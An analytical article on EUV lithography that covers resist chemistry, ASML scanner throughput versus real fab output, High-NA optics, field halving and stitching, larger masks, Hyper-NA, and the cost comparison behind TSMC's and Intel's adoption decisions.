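Most EUV resists are chemically amplified, a type that chipmakers already used with DUV. EUV photons release electrons, which break up certain molecules in the film and produce acid. During a bake after the exposure, each acid molecule moves through the film and triggers many reactions, so a few photons can change a lot of material. This movement also blurs the image. Work on DUV resists established a three-way trade-off between resolution, smooth edges and sensitivity to light, though *A Comparison of the Spatial Statistics of Random and Defined-Sequence Photoresist Films* cautions that the trade-off may operate differently with EUV.

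Metal-oxide resists consist of small clusters built around metal atoms, often tin, which absorb EUV more strongly than the carbon in ordinary resists. Exposure makes the clusters bond to one another and harden, with no acid to spread. If the resist in the contact-hole example absorbed 40% of the light instead of 20%, the variation would drop from 2.8% to 2.0% at the same dose. According to *Imec boosts metal-oxide resist performance* (van Gerven, 2026), these resists have finer resolution and smoother edges than chemically amplified ones, and need a lower dose to print a feature at the right size. But they react with humidity and airborne contaminants after exposure, so a wafer that waits too long may print differently from other wafers (Nenni, 2026, *Unraveling Dose Reduction in Metal Oxide Resists via Post-Exposure Bake Environment*).

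imec found a way to use this sensitivity to the surroundings. Its researchers raised the oxygen content of the air during the bake from 21% to 50%, and the resist became 15–20% more sensitive to light, according to All About Industries' *Imec Increases EUV Lithography Throughput With Oxygen Injection*. That would cut the necessary dose by 13–17%. For a 3400C at 60 mJ/cm², the throughput model gives 11–15% more wafers an hour. However, a lower dose still means fewer photons, and shot noise would rise by 7–10%. The gain is real only if the treated resist prints with no more defects than before, which factories will have to establish on their own patterns.

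### ASML's ratings and the 1,000 W source

ASML now rates the throughput of its low-NA scanners at a dose of 30 mJ/cm², but it used 20 mJ/cm² for earlier models, so older and newer ratings are not directly comparable. The table combines figures from Maas and colleagues, ASML's 2026 results calls and the roadmap in Tom's Hardware.

| Scanner | Availability to chipmakers | Rated wafers per hour | Dose (mJ/cm²) |
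|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3600D | 2021 | 160 | 30 |
| NXE:3800E | 2024 | 220, now 230 | 30 |
| NXE:3800F | 2027 | 260 | Presumably 30 |
| NXE:4200G | 2030–2031 | 300 or more | Presumably 30 |
| NXE:4200H | 2032–2033 | 330 or more | Presumably 30 |
| NXE:4600 | From about 2031 | 400 or more | Presumably 30 |

The first 3800Es ran at 195 wafers an hour, and ASML raised the figure through upgrades. In MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Christophe Fouquet says that the latest upgrade is from 220 to 230, and that ASML has also raised the specification of the 3800F from 250 to 260. Chief financial officer Roger Dassen says in the October call, transcribed in *ASML Holding NV* (2026), that ASML will introduce the 3800F in small quantities in 2027 and that the real effect on capacity will come from 2028.

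Scanners need a stronger light source to be rated above 300 wafers an hour. In February 2026, ASML announced that its source had reached 1,000 W. *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that Michael Purvis, ASML's lead technologist for EUV sources, told Reuters the system could sustain this power under customers' operating requirements. The demonstration was a proof of concept. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed no obstacles to industrialising it remain. This is ASML's view of its own product, and the announced dates leave years for the work.

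Sources also differ on when scanners will reach about 330 wafers an hour. Teun van Gogh, who runs ASML's low-NA line, told Reuters that customers could process that many by 2030. Fouquet gave 2031 in the first-quarter call, and the roadmap in Tom's Hardware shows the first scanner with that rating in 2032–2033. The early 2030s is therefore a safer planning date than 2030, and the scanners already in factories will not all change at once.

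According to the throughput model, a brighter source may not account for all of the gain from 220 to 330 wafers an hour, which shortens the time per wafer from 16.4 to 10.9 seconds. TechSpot says the current scanners use 600 W sources. If an increase from 600 to 1,000 W were the only change, the 3800E would have to spend 13.6 seconds on exposure and only 2.7 seconds on everything else, including 96 steps between fields and a change of wafer. That is hard to believe, because its predecessor needed about 10 seconds for everything but exposure. Either the stages must also get faster, or the starting power is below 600 W. Maas and colleagues said that ASML would introduce the 3800E with 400 W, and van Gerven associates the 600 W source with High-NA scanners. Starting from 400 W, the overhead would be a more plausible 7.3 seconds.

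van Gerven reports that ASML expects to reach 400–500 wafers an hour eventually. At 500, a wafer gets 7.2 seconds for exposure and overhead together. With 1,000 W available, much of the remaining work is mechanical, since the stages have to accelerate harder without losing their nanometre accuracy.

### Output in a working factory

A scanner's rating is its throughput in a good hour at a modest dose. The acceptance test for the 3800E specifies a collector free of tin deposits. Over a whole year, the average scanner has fallen far short of its rating.

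Data in Maas and colleagues suggest that each EUV scanner exposed an average of about 945 wafers a day in 2022, or 39 an hour. The models in use were rated at about 110 to 160 wafers an hour. The estimate divides the 52 million wafers exposed that year by 365 days and an average of about 151 scanners. The cumulative number of wafers exposed rose from 59 million to 111 million during the year, while ASML's count of scanners shipped rose from 127 to 181. Chen (2023), in *Assessing EUV Wafer Output*, fitted a curve to ASML's data and reached a similar estimate of 904 wafers a day for the last quarter of 2022.

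ASML almost certainly counted exposures in these figures, so a wafer with 15 EUV layers appears 15 times. If it had counted each wafer only once, 945 wafers a day with 15 layers each would mean more than 14,000 exposures a day, but the fastest model in the fleet could make only 3,840 at its full rating.

Chen considers several explanations, including that scanners stood idle more than 60% of the time or ran at doses above 100 mJ/cm². A combination of milder causes is enough to explain an average of 39 wafers an hour. In the throughput model, a 3400C at 60 mJ/cm² exposes 83 wafers an hour. A pellicle that passes 81% of the light over two crossings reduces that to 71. Availability, the share of time the machine is ready for production, was around 90% when EUV entered volume production, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML’s road to 1000-watt EUV source power*. That reduces the rate to 64. The scanner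 would average 39 if it exposed wafers for about 60% of the time it was ready. The dose and pellicle loss used here are illustrative, but a dose well above 30 mJ/cm² is realistic for fine layers, and ASML quotes High-NA throughput at 50 mJ/cm².

Scanners that are ready to run can sit idle for many reasons. Each one is linked to a machine that coats wafers with resist and develops it, and a fault in either stops both. Wafers arrive unevenly from the hundreds of other steps in the factory. Engineers also use scanner time to test new masks and recipes. The 2022 average also includes dozens of scanners that had left ASML but were still being set up, as well as scanners that chipmakers and institutes kept for research. Test wafers count towards the 39 an hour, so the average for product wafers was even lower.

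A heavily used scanner does much better. Maas and colleagues report that the best NXE:3600D averaged more than 2,900 wafers a day over one week in June 2022, about 76% of its rating. Few machines sustain that rate. In all of 2022, 51 scanners each exposed more than half a million wafers, or more than about 1,370 a day, up from 15 scanners in 2021. Those 51 were only 40% of the machines ASML had shipped before 2022.

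ASML's planning advice from that period already allowed for the shortfall. *ASML to Ship 30 EUV Scanners in 2019* (Shilov, 2019) reports ASML's estimate that a factory needed one scanner per EUV layer for every 45,000 or so wafers it started each month. That is about 1,480 exposures a day, or 62 an hour. Shilov gives the scanner then on sale a rating of 155 wafers an hour, while ASML gave 125, so the rule assumed 40–50% of the rating. At that rate, a scanner would make 540,000 exposures a year, slightly more than the 500,000 that 51 scanners each passed in 2022. The rule therefore describes a well-run production scanner, since the average for all the scanners ASML had shipped was about a third lower.

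The 3800E is rated at 230 wafers an hour. In production it would expose 92–115 an hour under the planning rule of 40–50% of the rating, or 58–69 at the fleet's 2022 share of roughly 25–30%. Patel assumes 75 wafers an hour, between these two ranges, in estimating how many scanners are needed to make a gigawatt of AI chips. Using the full 230 would overstate each scanner's output by a factor of three.

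## What does High-NA change about the features and chips that can be printed?

A High-NA scanner uses the same 13.5 nm light as a low-NA scanner, but its optics gather a wider cone of it. Raising the NA from 0.33 to 0.55 reduces the smallest half-pitch that one exposure can print from 13 nm to 8 nm. The wider cone also halves the area the scanner can print at once and leaves less room for focus errors.

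### Resolution and density

According to ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B* page, the current High-NA model prints features 1.7 times smaller than low-NA scanners can, for a transistor density 2.9 times higher. The density figure is the square of the size figure because features shrink in both length and width. The 1.7 is the ratio of the two numerical apertures, 0.55/0.33 = 1.67, rounded up. The stated resolutions of 13 nm for low-NA and 8 nm for High-NA give slightly smaller gains, with features 1.6 times smaller and density 2.6 times higher.

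Real chips gain less than this because their parts do not all shrink together. Logic designers build circuits from small standard blocks called cells. A cell's height depends on the pitch of the wires that cross it, and its width on the spacing of the transistor gates. Gates in today's leading processes are more than 40 nm apart, even though one low-NA exposure can print lines 26 nm apart, because shorter gates leak more current and the contacts between them need room. If finer printing shrinks a cell only in height, its density rises at most 1.7-fold. If such cells fill half of a chip and the rest does not shrink, the whole chip becomes only about 1.26 times denser.

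The comparison also assumes a single exposure on each machine, but chipmakers already print finer lines by exposing a layer several times. According to imec's *High NA EUV lithography*, the most critical wiring layers of the A14 and A10 nodes need lines no more than 20 nm apart. Low-NA scanners would need three or four masks to print such a layer, and imec has printed the same layout with one High-NA mask. High-NA therefore reduces the number of exposures for that layer without putting the wires closer together.

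Printing a pattern in resist is also easier than turning it into working wires. In 2024 imec printed lines in a metal-oxide resist at a 16 nm pitch, which is a half-pitch of 8 nm, High-NA's full resolution. The finest metal lines it reported in 2025 had a pitch of 20 nm when it filled trenches with metal and 18 nm when it etched the lines from a ruthenium film. It expects the smallest pitch that yields well to stay above 16 nm. SemiWiki's figure of 16–18 nm half-pitch for volume production indicates that low-NA scanners also fall short of their optical limit. High-NA may therefore keep its relative advantage in practice, though imec's results come from a research line.

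High-NA scanners also produce a sharper image. Their wider optics catch more of the light that the mask pattern diffracts, which increases the contrast between light and dark areas at the wafer. ASML puts the gain at 40%. With higher contrast, small variations in light move the edge of a feature less, so features come out more uniform.

How much light this saves depends on the pattern, so a single percentage would be misleading. *The High NA EUV exposure tool* (van Schoot, Lok and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on a small research scanner in Berkeley, which printed contact holes with a 16 nm half-pitch (32 nm pitch) under conditions imitating low-NA and High-NA scanners. With the High-NA settings, the holes varied 28% less in size, and the dose fell by 9%, from 63 to 57.5 mJ/cm². For holes and pillars at a 29 nm pitch, imec found an 18–42% improvement in uniformity and an improvement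 of about 60% in dose. The difference is probably due in part to imec's finer pattern, which is closer to the low-NA limit, where low-NA contrast is poor.

High-NA also gives designers more freedom in how they lay out a chip. To make dense layers printable, they have long restricted the wires in each layer to one direction, so connecting two neighbouring wires takes a detour through another layer. imec has printed layers with wires in both directions at pitches of 22 and 28 nm. It also reports that curved shapes can make a standard cell 20% smaller while leaving more space between its lowest wires. At that size, 1.25 times as many cells fit in the same area without finer lines.

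### Why the exposure field shrinks

The field shrinks because of the angles at which light strikes the mask. Optics that reduce an image widen the cone of light by the same factor, so the cone is narrower at the mask than at the wafer. With the usual fourfold reduction, the NA at the mask is 0.33/4 = 0.083 in a low-NA scanner and would be 0.55/4 = 0.138 in a High-NA one. The corresponding cones extend 4.7° and 7.9° to either side of their axis.

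An EUV mask is a mirror, so the axis of the incoming cone of light must tilt by more than the cone's half-angle to keep it separate from the reflected cone. A low-NA scanner tilts it by 6°, and the steepest rays arrive at 10.7°. A High-NA scanner with fourfold reduction would need a tilt of more than 8°, and van Schoot and colleagues show its steepest rays arriving at about 18°. The mask's molybdenum and silicon layers reflect well only up to about 11°. As the angle grows, the extra distance that light travels through each pair of layers shrinks, by 2% at 11° and 5% at 18°. A compromise layer thickness can cover angles up to 11°, but not up to 18°.

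A stronger reduction narrows the cone of light at the mask, but it also shrinks the printed area. In 2013 engineers at ASML and ZEISS considered an eightfold reduction in both directions, which would have cut the field to a quarter of its normal size and made the machine slow. They had also considered a full-field design with an NA of 0.45, but judged it too close to 0.33 to be worthwhile. In 2014 they proposed using the stronger reduction only along the scan direction, because the light tilts only in that direction.

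High-NA optics therefore shrink the pattern eightfold along the scan and fourfold across it. Optics with different magnifications in two directions are called anamorphic, like the cinema lenses that squeeze a wide picture onto ordinary film. The eightfold reduction narrows the cone to 3.9° on either side of the axis, which fits within a 6° tilt. The mask keeps its usual pattern area of 104 × 132 mm, but the mask maker stretches the pattern along the scan so that it has the right proportions on the wafer. The field becomes

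(104 / 4) × (132 / 8) = 26 × 16.5 mm

or 429 mm², half the old area of 858 mm².

A High-NA scanner has to expose twice as many fields to cover a wafer. Semiconductor Engineering's *Are Larger Reticle Sizes On The Horizon?* says this halves throughput, but ASML has avoided much of the loss by moving the stages faster. Van Schoot and colleagues report that the wafer stage accelerates about twice as fast as before and the mask stage four times as fast. The mask stage needs the larger increase because it now travels 8 mm for every millimetre of wafer, instead of 4 mm.

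### A thinner slice in focus

The image is sharp only within a certain distance above and below the plane of best focus. Engineers call this range the depth of focus:

depth of focus = k2 × λ / NA²

The factor k2 depends on the pattern, the illumination and the amount of blur the process can tolerate. Depth of focus shrinks with the square of the numerical aperture for two reasons. A wider cone of light spreads faster as it leaves the focal plane, so a given focus error produces more blur, and the finer features it prints can tolerate less blur. Raising the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 cuts the depth of focus to (0.33/0.55)² = 36% of its former value, or from 124 nm to 45 nm if k2 is 1.

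The resist's thickness, any unevenness in the wafer and any error in its height must all fit within the depth of focus. If that depth were 45 nm, a 30 nm film would leave 15 nm for unevenness and height error across a 300 mm wafer. Tom's Hardware reports that High-NA resists are thinner than 30 nm. If a film absorbs 20% of the light, a film half as thick absorbs about 10.6%, so its shot noise is 37% higher at the same dose. The added noise offsets some of the benefit of the sharper image. A thinner film also protects the layers below it less during etching.

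Sources disagree about how much depth of focus is available in practice. A SemiWiki article puts it below 30 nm and argues that High-NA cannot leave room for a reasonably thick resist, especially since processing may remove half of the film. ASML expects more than 30 nm, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *ASML High NA EUV 走向量產 已有4家客戶完成裝機* (2026). To reach it, ASML is relying on better levelling software, focus corrections and a clamp that extends to 148 mm, presumably from the centre of the 150 mm-radius wafer.

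Intel's experience counts against the strongest version of the objection. In a joint announcement with Intel, ASML (2026) reports that Intel already makes some processors with High-NA on selected layers, and that those layers perform at least as well as comparable ones printed with low-NA. However, low-NA can also print these layers, so they do not test focus at 16 or 18 nm pitch. imec still lists depth of focus among the problems it is working on. *International Conference on EUVL 2025 Conference Report* (Itani, 2025) reports that the steering committee of the main EUV conference ranked depth of focus as part of its third-largest concern for 2025, behind resists and masks.

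### An AI processor in half a field

A die of 26 × 31 mm has an area of 806 mm², close to that of Nvidia's H100. It fits in a low-NA field with 2 mm to spare, but it is nearly twice as long as a High-NA field. Some dies with less area than the High-NA field's 429 mm² don't fit either. A 20 × 20 mm die covers only 400 mm², but both sides are longer than the field's 16.5 mm side. The largest square die that fits has an area of 272 mm².

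Smaller chips have fewer problems. *Stitching enablement for anamorphic imaging* (Maslow, Wiaux and colleagues, 2020) notes that most applications use chips smaller than half a field. Fouquet told Reuters that memory makers can adopt High-NA more easily because their chips are smaller (The Business Times, *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*). Memory dies can still be a problem if a full field contains an odd number of rows. With five rows, for example, the boundary between two High-NA fields would cut through the third row.

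If a die is too big for the High-NA field, the chipmaker can expose its two halves separately and join them on the wafer, which is called stitching. Alternatively, the designer can split the processor into smaller dies and connect them in the package. Neither is necessary for layers that DUV or low-NA scanners print, because those scanners still have the full field. A chipmaker could also avoid the problem by not using High-NA for any of a large chip's layers, but it would then need more exposures on its low-NA scanners.

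AI chip designers already split large chips into multiple dies. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, for example, join two dies of nearly full-field size with a link that runs at 10 terabytes per second. Smaller dies also waste less silicon. Assuming fatal defects occur at random at an average rate of 0.1 per square centimetre, about 45% of 800 mm² dies would have none, compared with 67% of 400 mm² dies. The manufacturer can test the small dies before packaging and use only the good ones.

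But each connection between dies takes up area, uses energy, and carries less data than wiring within a die. Itani reports that the committee considers stitching more efficient than cutting a wafer apart and reassembling the pieces. The committee consists of lithography specialists, so packaging engineers might judge the two approaches differently.

### Joining two exposures

To stitch a layer, the scanner prints one half of the die from one mask and the other half from a second mask. Wires that run from one half to the other have to meet at the seam. In a single layer with a 20 nm pitch, as many as 1.3 million wires could cross a 26 mm seam.

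If the second exposure lands 1 nm to one side, two 10 nm-wide wires overlap across only 9 nm of their width. If it lands too far along the wires, the ends may not meet, and if it lands too close, the overlapping ends receive extra light and print at the wrong width. *Design and process-friendly High-NA EUV stitching options* (2024) adds that the two exposures can differ in dose and focus, and that errors between the two masks contribute to the misalignment.

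Light from each exposure also reaches the other side of the seam. The dark parts of an EUV mask and the black border around its pattern still reflect a little light, and the blurred edge of each image extends into its neighbour. Software can correct for this by changing the mask shapes near the seam, but the mask maker must be able to produce the corrected shapes, so *High NA EUV stitching* (2024) calls for masks with finer resolution.

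Early tests used low-NA scanners to imitate stitching. Van Schoot and colleagues report that imec joined lines at pitches of 36 and 24 nm, and contact holes at 48 nm. At the 36 nm pitch, line width near the seam varied by less than 1 nm across the field. However, the stitched areas showed more local variation than the rest of the pattern, and the tests did not cover the finest pitches that High-NA can print. In February 2026, imec still listed stitching as an unsolved problem.

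Designers can make the seam less risky by keeping demanding patterns away from it. Maslow and colleagues proposed an exclusion band about 1 µm wide, which would take up a negligible 0.026 mm² on a die 26 mm wide. The main difficulty is arranging the processor so that few fine wires need to cross the middle. 聯合新聞網 mentions a much wider compensation zone of 175 µm in ASML's current approach. If designers had to leave all of it empty, they would lose 4.6 mm², or about 0.6% of the die. Intel offers its customers a design kit with stitching rules and also supports arranging chips to fit in the smaller field.

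Each stitched layer has to align with layers that other scanners printed in full fields. In the low-NA tests that van Schoot and colleagues describe, the mismatch between half-field and full-field exposures was 0.6–0.8 nm, within the 1.1 nm specification.

Stitching also slows the scanner. Tom's Hardware lists the EXE:5200B at 175 wafers an hour without stitching and 135 with it, a loss of 23%. Each wafer takes 26.7 seconds instead of 20.6 because the scanner needs two masks to cover the same area. ASML limits this delay with a storage unit inside the scanner, according to a trade-press report quoted on TechPowerUp. The machine exposes the first half-fields on a whole batch of wafers, stores the wafers, changes the mask and then exposes the second half-fields, so it changes masks once per batch instead of once per wafer. In September 2026, ASML said the 5200B had reached 135 wafers an hour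 in acceptance tests, which matches the roadmap's rating with stitching.

### A mask twice as long

A longer mask would restore the full 26 × 33 mm field, so the scanner could print an 800 mm² processor in one scan, without a seam. At an eightfold reduction, the field's 33 mm side needs a pattern 264 mm long. Today's masks are 6 inches (152 mm) square, but a 6 × 12 inch (152 × 305 mm) mask would have enough room.

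Larger masks could also make scanners faster. ASML puts the gain at about 40%, according to All About Industries' *Larger Masks Are Expected to Pave the Way for High-NA EUV*. That would raise the unstitched rating from 175 wafers an hour to 245 and save about 5.9 seconds per wafer. The scanner would make roughly 96 fewer stops between fields, so each avoided stop would have to save about 60 milliseconds, which is plausible because the stages brake and reverse between scans. Large dies would gain more compared with today's stitching, because the scanner would no longer need two masks for each layer.

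Every machine that makes, writes, inspects, cleans, stores or carries masks is designed for the 6-inch square. Semiconductor Engineering describes the switch to a larger mask as a near-complete replacement of the mask-making infrastructure. Larger masks would be more likely to have flaws beneath their reflective layers. If half of all blank masks had no serious flaws at the present size, only about a quarter would have none at twice the area, assuming that flaws fall at random. The scanner's mask stage would also have to carry a heavier mask at the same acceleration.

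Support for larger masks has grown slowly. Intel has promoted the format for more than three years and hosted a 2024 workshop on the standards, blanks and handling equipment it would need (SPIE, *2nd Annual Workshop on Large EUV Mask Format*, 2024). That year, Fouquet called the larger masks "a no-brainer" (van Gerven, *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks*, 2024). Yet Itani's 2025 conference report notes a surprising lack of discussion of the subject.

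The main change came in September 2026, when ASML and TSMC (2026) announced an industry initiative to introduce what they call 12-inch masks. They aim to have a pilot line by 2031 and scanners ready for advanced production by 2033. Samsung supports the initiative through the Large Size Mask Consortium, according to HotHardware's *ASML, TSMC, And Samsung Team Up To Solve Next-Gen Chip Bottleneck*. TSMC's participation matters because it makes most of the largest AI processors and, according to TNW's *TSMC backs ASML’s plan for bigger masks*, had been the most conspicuous holdout on High-NA. The other suppliers at the launch expressed interest in joining, which is not a commitment to build the equipment.

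TSMC plans to start volume production with High-NA in 2030, using 6-inch masks. Even if the initiative keeps to its schedule, until about 2033 any AI processor with High-NA layers will have to fit in half a field, consist of smaller dies or include a stitched seam.

### Hyper-NA

ASML is also studying raising the NA to about 0.75, which it calls Hyper-NA. At the same k1 as High-NA, the smallest half-pitch would fall from 8 nm to about 6 nm. Chipmakers could then use a single exposure for layers that would need several with High-NA. The table shows what they would give up, with k1 set to 0.33 and k2 to 1. The last column gives the contrast of the finest lines that each aperture can form, where 1 is a perfect image.

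| NA | Half-pitch | Depth of focus | Share of low-NA depth | Contrast with ordinary light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 13.5 nm | 124 nm | 100% | 0.89 |
| 0.55 | 8.1 nm | 45 nm | 36% | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 5.9 nm | 24 nm | 19% | 0.44 |

Hyper-NA would have little more than half the depth of focus of High-NA, so resists would have to become thinner again. Ronse, De Gendt and Hendrickx (2024) identify this as a limit. Tom's Hardware also mentions a blur of about 2 nm from electrons moving through the resist, which better optics would not remove.

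The loss of contrast comes from polarisation, the direction in which a light wave's electric field vibrates. Two beams arriving from opposite sides form the image of a set of lines. When their fields vibrate along the lines, the fields are parallel whatever the angle between the beams, so the beams interfere fully. Fields that vibrate across the lines tilt with the beams, which reduces the contrast to the cosine of the angle between the beams. For the finest lines, this equals 1 − 2 × NA², or 0.78 at an NA of 0.33 and 0.40 at 0.55. Above an NA of 0.71 it becomes negative, so this light is brightest where the image should be dark. Ordinary light contains both orientations equally, and the table gives their average.

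Kurt Ronse of imec told EE Times that polarisation quickly destroys contrast above a numerical aperture of 0.55, according to TweakTown's *ASML expects it will offer Hyper-NA chipmaking machines by 2030*. Polarisers could remove the harmful orientation, but even a perfect one would discard half of unpolarised light, so the scanner would have to slow down or use a source twice as bright. Researchers at the Institute of Science Tokyo describe the effect as "not negligible" even in High-NA, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *High-NA EU Lithography* (2026).

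A shorter wavelength would print finer lines without a wider cone of light, but the mirrors make this difficult. Van Schoot and colleagues explain that below 13 nm, light penetrates deeper into the reflective layers, which then work over a narrower range of wavelengths and angles. Less of the source's light would be usable, and the optics would need to be larger and reduce the pattern more, which would shrink the field again.

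The size of the optics seems less of an obstacle for Hyper-NA than it was for High-NA. ASML's research director, Jos Benschop, explained in an interview that the company can keep the optics compact by moving the last mirror closer to the wafer (summarised in van Gerven, 2025, *ASML teases detail of hyper-NA EUV optics*). However, the mirror then reflects more unwanted light. ASML also wants all its EUV scanners to share a platform, which would spare it from designing an entirely new machine.

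ASML's expected date for Hyper-NA has moved back. Its 2024 roadmap showed Hyper-NA at around 2030. At a 2026 conference, Benschop said chipmakers would probably need the next step by the second half of the 2030s, according to Malik's *The Future Of EUV*. ASML has not committed to building Hyper-NA. Fouquet told investors in November 2024 that the company would go ahead when customers needed it and the business case made sense.

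## Who is using High-NA, and when is it worth its price?

A High-NA scanner costs about $400 million and a low-NA scanner about $200 million, according to Reuters. A High-NA scanner can print a chip's densest layers in one exposure instead of the two to four needed with low-NA scanners, which also require more etching and deposition between exposures. Which option is cheaper depends on how fast each scanner works, how many low-NA exposures one High-NA exposure replaces, and what the additional steps cost.

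### The cost of an exposure

The scanner's contribution to the cost of one exposure is

cost per exposure = price / (hours in its working life × wafers per hour)

SemiAnalysis' *Intel's 14A Magic Bullet* says a High-NA scanner depreciates by more than $150,000 a day, which matches writing off $400 million over about seven years. On the same schedule, a low-NA scanner depreciates by about $78,000 a day. ASML rates its current High-NA model, the EXE:5200B, at 175 wafers an hour and the low-NA NXE:3800E at 230. If both reach 45% of their rating, the middle of the range in ASML's old planning rule, each exposure costs about $83 in depreciation on the High-NA scanner and $32 on the low-NA one. The High-NA exposure is 2.6 times as expensive, and that ratio holds as long as the two scanners have the same working life and utilisation.

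IBM similarly estimated, from simulations and its own work on a High-NA scanner, that a High-NA exposure costs roughly 2.5 times as much as a low-NA one, Patel and Koch (2025) report in *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share*. They conclude that High-NA saves money only when one exposure replaces at least three low-NA exposures.

The two ratings hold at different doses, 50 mJ/cm² for High-NA and 30 for low-NA. *ASML Dilemma* (Patel, Koch and Graphein, 2023) supports comparing them this way by explaining that when a chipmaker splits a dense layer between two masks, each exposure prints features about twice as large as the final ones, and larger features need much less light. If the layer needed 50 mJ/cm² on both scanners, the earlier throughput model, with 7.3 seconds of overhead, would give the 3800E about 170 wafers an hour, and the cost ratio would fall to 1.9.

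The table compares several cases, counting only the cost of the scanners and holding their prices constant.

| Case | Low-NA wafers per hour | High-NA wafers per hour | Cost ratio | High-NA is cheaper if it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's ratings | 230 | 175 | 2.6 | 3 exposures |
| Both at 50 mJ/cm² | 170 | 175 | 1.9 | 2 exposures |
| Large die with a stitched seam | 230 | 135 | 3.4 | 4 exposures |
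| Faster low-NA model (NXE:3800F, 2027) | 260 | 175 | 3.0 | 3 exposures |
| 12-inch masks, 40% faster | 230 | 245 | 1.9 | 2 exposures |

High-NA is hardest to justify for large AI processors, at least until 12-inch masks arrive. Stitching slows the scanner so much that one exposure has to replace four for the scanner to be worth its price. Patel and Koch report that Intel estimates the larger masks would raise productivity by 23–50%. But a scanner that can handle them will presumably cost more.

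ASML can also change the comparison by changing its prices. Shilov (2026), in *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC*, reports that the company wants to charge more for its low-NA scanners. At the rated speeds, raising the low-NA price 31%, to about $263 million, would bring the ratio down to 2.

### The cost of the extra steps

Scanner costs alone understate the case for High-NA, because each low-NA exposure also requires other process steps. In Intel's comparison of the two approaches on a metal layer for 14A, its next major process, the low-NA version needs three exposures and more than 40 process steps. The first exposure prints the ridges for film-based pitch halving, and the other two trim the resulting lines and add the wider features. High-NA replaces all three exposures with one. IBM found that the low-NA method takes about twice as many steps as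 the High-NA one, so Intel probably saves around 20 steps.

IBM also estimated the cost of the whole layer. A low-NA version with four exposures would cost 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as a High-NA version. The exposures themselves explain a ratio of 4 / 2.5 = 1.6, so the remaining difference has to come from the other steps. Let a low-NA exposure cost 1 unit, a High-NA exposure 2.5 units, and the other steps in the High-NA layer s units. If the low-NA version needs twice as many of those steps, IBM's lower estimate implies

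(4 + 2s) / (2.5 + s) = 1.7

which gives s ≈ 0.8. The other steps in the High-NA layer would then cost almost as much as a low-NA exposure.

This matters for layers that need only two low-NA exposures, which Patel and Koch consider cheaper to make with low-NA. Two low-NA exposures cost 2 units, half a unit less than one High-NA exposure. That advantage disappears if splitting the layer adds more than half a unit of cost in other steps. When s is 0.8, that would mean about 60% more steps, which double patterning could plausibly need. The calculation is rough, since IBM's figure of 2.5 may already include steps such as coating the wafer with resist, but it suggests that the break-even point lies between two and three exposures.

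ASML's chief financial officer said SemiAnalysis had underestimated the value of avoiding double and quadruple patterning, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML fires back at accusations that its next-gen High-NA EUV chipmaking tools*. Intel's Mark Phillips made a narrower claim, that High-NA is cost-effective for the layers with the smallest features (*High-NA EUV lithography is more cost-effective than low-NA EUV double patterning*). ASML sells the scanners and Intel has already bought several, so both companies have an interest in the answer. But SemiAnalysis agrees with them about layers that need three or more exposures, so the dispute is mainly about layers that need two.

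Yield could matter more than any of these costs. If a finished wafer is worth $20,000 (an assumed figure), one percentage point of yield is worth $200, more than twice the scanner cost of a High-NA exposure. High-NA ought to improve yield eventually because it needs fewer steps, which leaves fewer chances for a fatal error, but the evidence so far shows only similar yields. Intel's early contact holes yielded about as well with High-NA as with low-NA multi-patterning, and in July 2026 ASML said yields on a commercial product matched those of its low-NA platform.

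A single High-NA exposure may not always be enough. IBM warned that it might leave too wide a gap between the ends of neighbouring metal lines, a problem the low-NA method handles well with a separate cutting exposure. Chipmakers might then need an extra tool that reshapes the pattern by etching in one direction. Chen, in *High-NA Hard Sell*, expects some contact-hole layers to need two High-NA exposures where low-NA would need three. At a cost ratio of 2.6, those two exposures would cost more than five low-NA exposures, far more than the three they would replace.

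Even where High-NA is cheaper, it saves little per wafer at first. Patel and Koch found a cost advantage in only about three metal layers of Intel's 14A process, which has roughly 100 layers. At the scanner costs above, replacing three exposures with one saves about $12 per layer, or about $35 per wafer across the three layers, before counting the other steps. A chipmaker has to weigh these savings against the risk of building a new process around scanners that cost billions of dollars in total.

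### Why TSMC waited

TSMC has had access to High-NA for years. According to van Gerven's *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (2025), it received one of the five EXE:5000s, ASML's first High-NA model, which is meant for research. TSMC executive Kevin Zhang said in 2025 that the company would adopt the technology when it "provides a meaningful, measurable benefit", and that its engineers could still get enough improvement from low-NA (van Gerven, 2025). In 2026 TSMC said it had no plans to use High-NA for its A13 and A12 processes, both due in 2029.

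Fouquet told analysts in July that the cost objection was temporary, because ASML was still making the new platform as mature as the old one. Raaijmakers (2026), in *TSMC waits, Intel pays for high-NA EUV*, suspected that the two companies were negotiating through the media. He also thought the commotion over High-NA served mainly to support share prices.

On 8 September 2026, TSMC and ASML jointly announced that TSMC intends to use High-NA in volume production from 2030 and expects to use it on more layers as transistors become more complex (ASML, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* speculates that A10 or A11 is the most likely process to use it first.

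The commitment is consistent with TSMC's earlier doubts, because the date TSMC has chosen almost exactly matches one that Patel and colleagues calculated in 2023. They found that low-NA double patterning would remain cheaper until about the 1 nm generation, which they expected in 2030 or later. They reasoned that chipmakers would by then be stacking transistors instead of shrinking them. Dose requirements would stop rising while light sources and resists kept improving, which would make High-NA competitive on cost.

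### Why Intel went first

Intel has been using High-NA on products since mid-2026. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel prints selected layers of some Panther Lake processors, laptop chips made with its 18A process, on High-NA scanners in Oregon. Intel has qualified those layers on both High-NA and standard EUV scanners, so it can send a wafer to whichever is free. Naga Chandrasekaran, who runs Intel's manufacturing business, says this gives customers more output from the machines Intel already has.

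Panther Lake shows that High-NA can make products Intel is willing to sell, but it is weaker evidence that the scanners are worth buying. Intel had already paid for them to develop later processes, and using an idle scanner makes sense whatever it cost.

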